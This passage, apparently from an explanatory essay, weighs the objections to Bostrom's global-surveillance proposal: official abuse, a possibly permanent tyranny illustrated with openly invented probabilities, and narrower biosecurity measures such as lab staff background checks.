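Officials could also abuse the system, since a government that can see everyone preparing a weapon can also see everyone organising a strike, meeting a journalist or planning to vote against it. Bostrom's illustration includes supervision of the officials and automatic blurring of private images, but the government could switch those protections off.

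The most serious objection to such surveillance is that a tyranny equipped with it might never end. Past dictatorships fell partly because people could organise in secret. Suppose that surveillance removed a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of devastation but created a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of permanent tyranny. Over a century, it would remove about a 10 per cent chance of devastation and add about an 18 per cent chance of tyranny. These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks devastation is much more likely would favour surveillance.

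Bostrom shares much of this concern. He warns that building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" creates a risk even if nobody intends to use it, and writes that his arguments "by no means settle" whether more surveillance would be desirable, because other considerations also matter. For biology, he lists narrower measures that would give partial protection, including background checks on laboratory staff and licences for amateurs. These would affect thousands or millions of people instead of eight billion, and a later government could repeal them.
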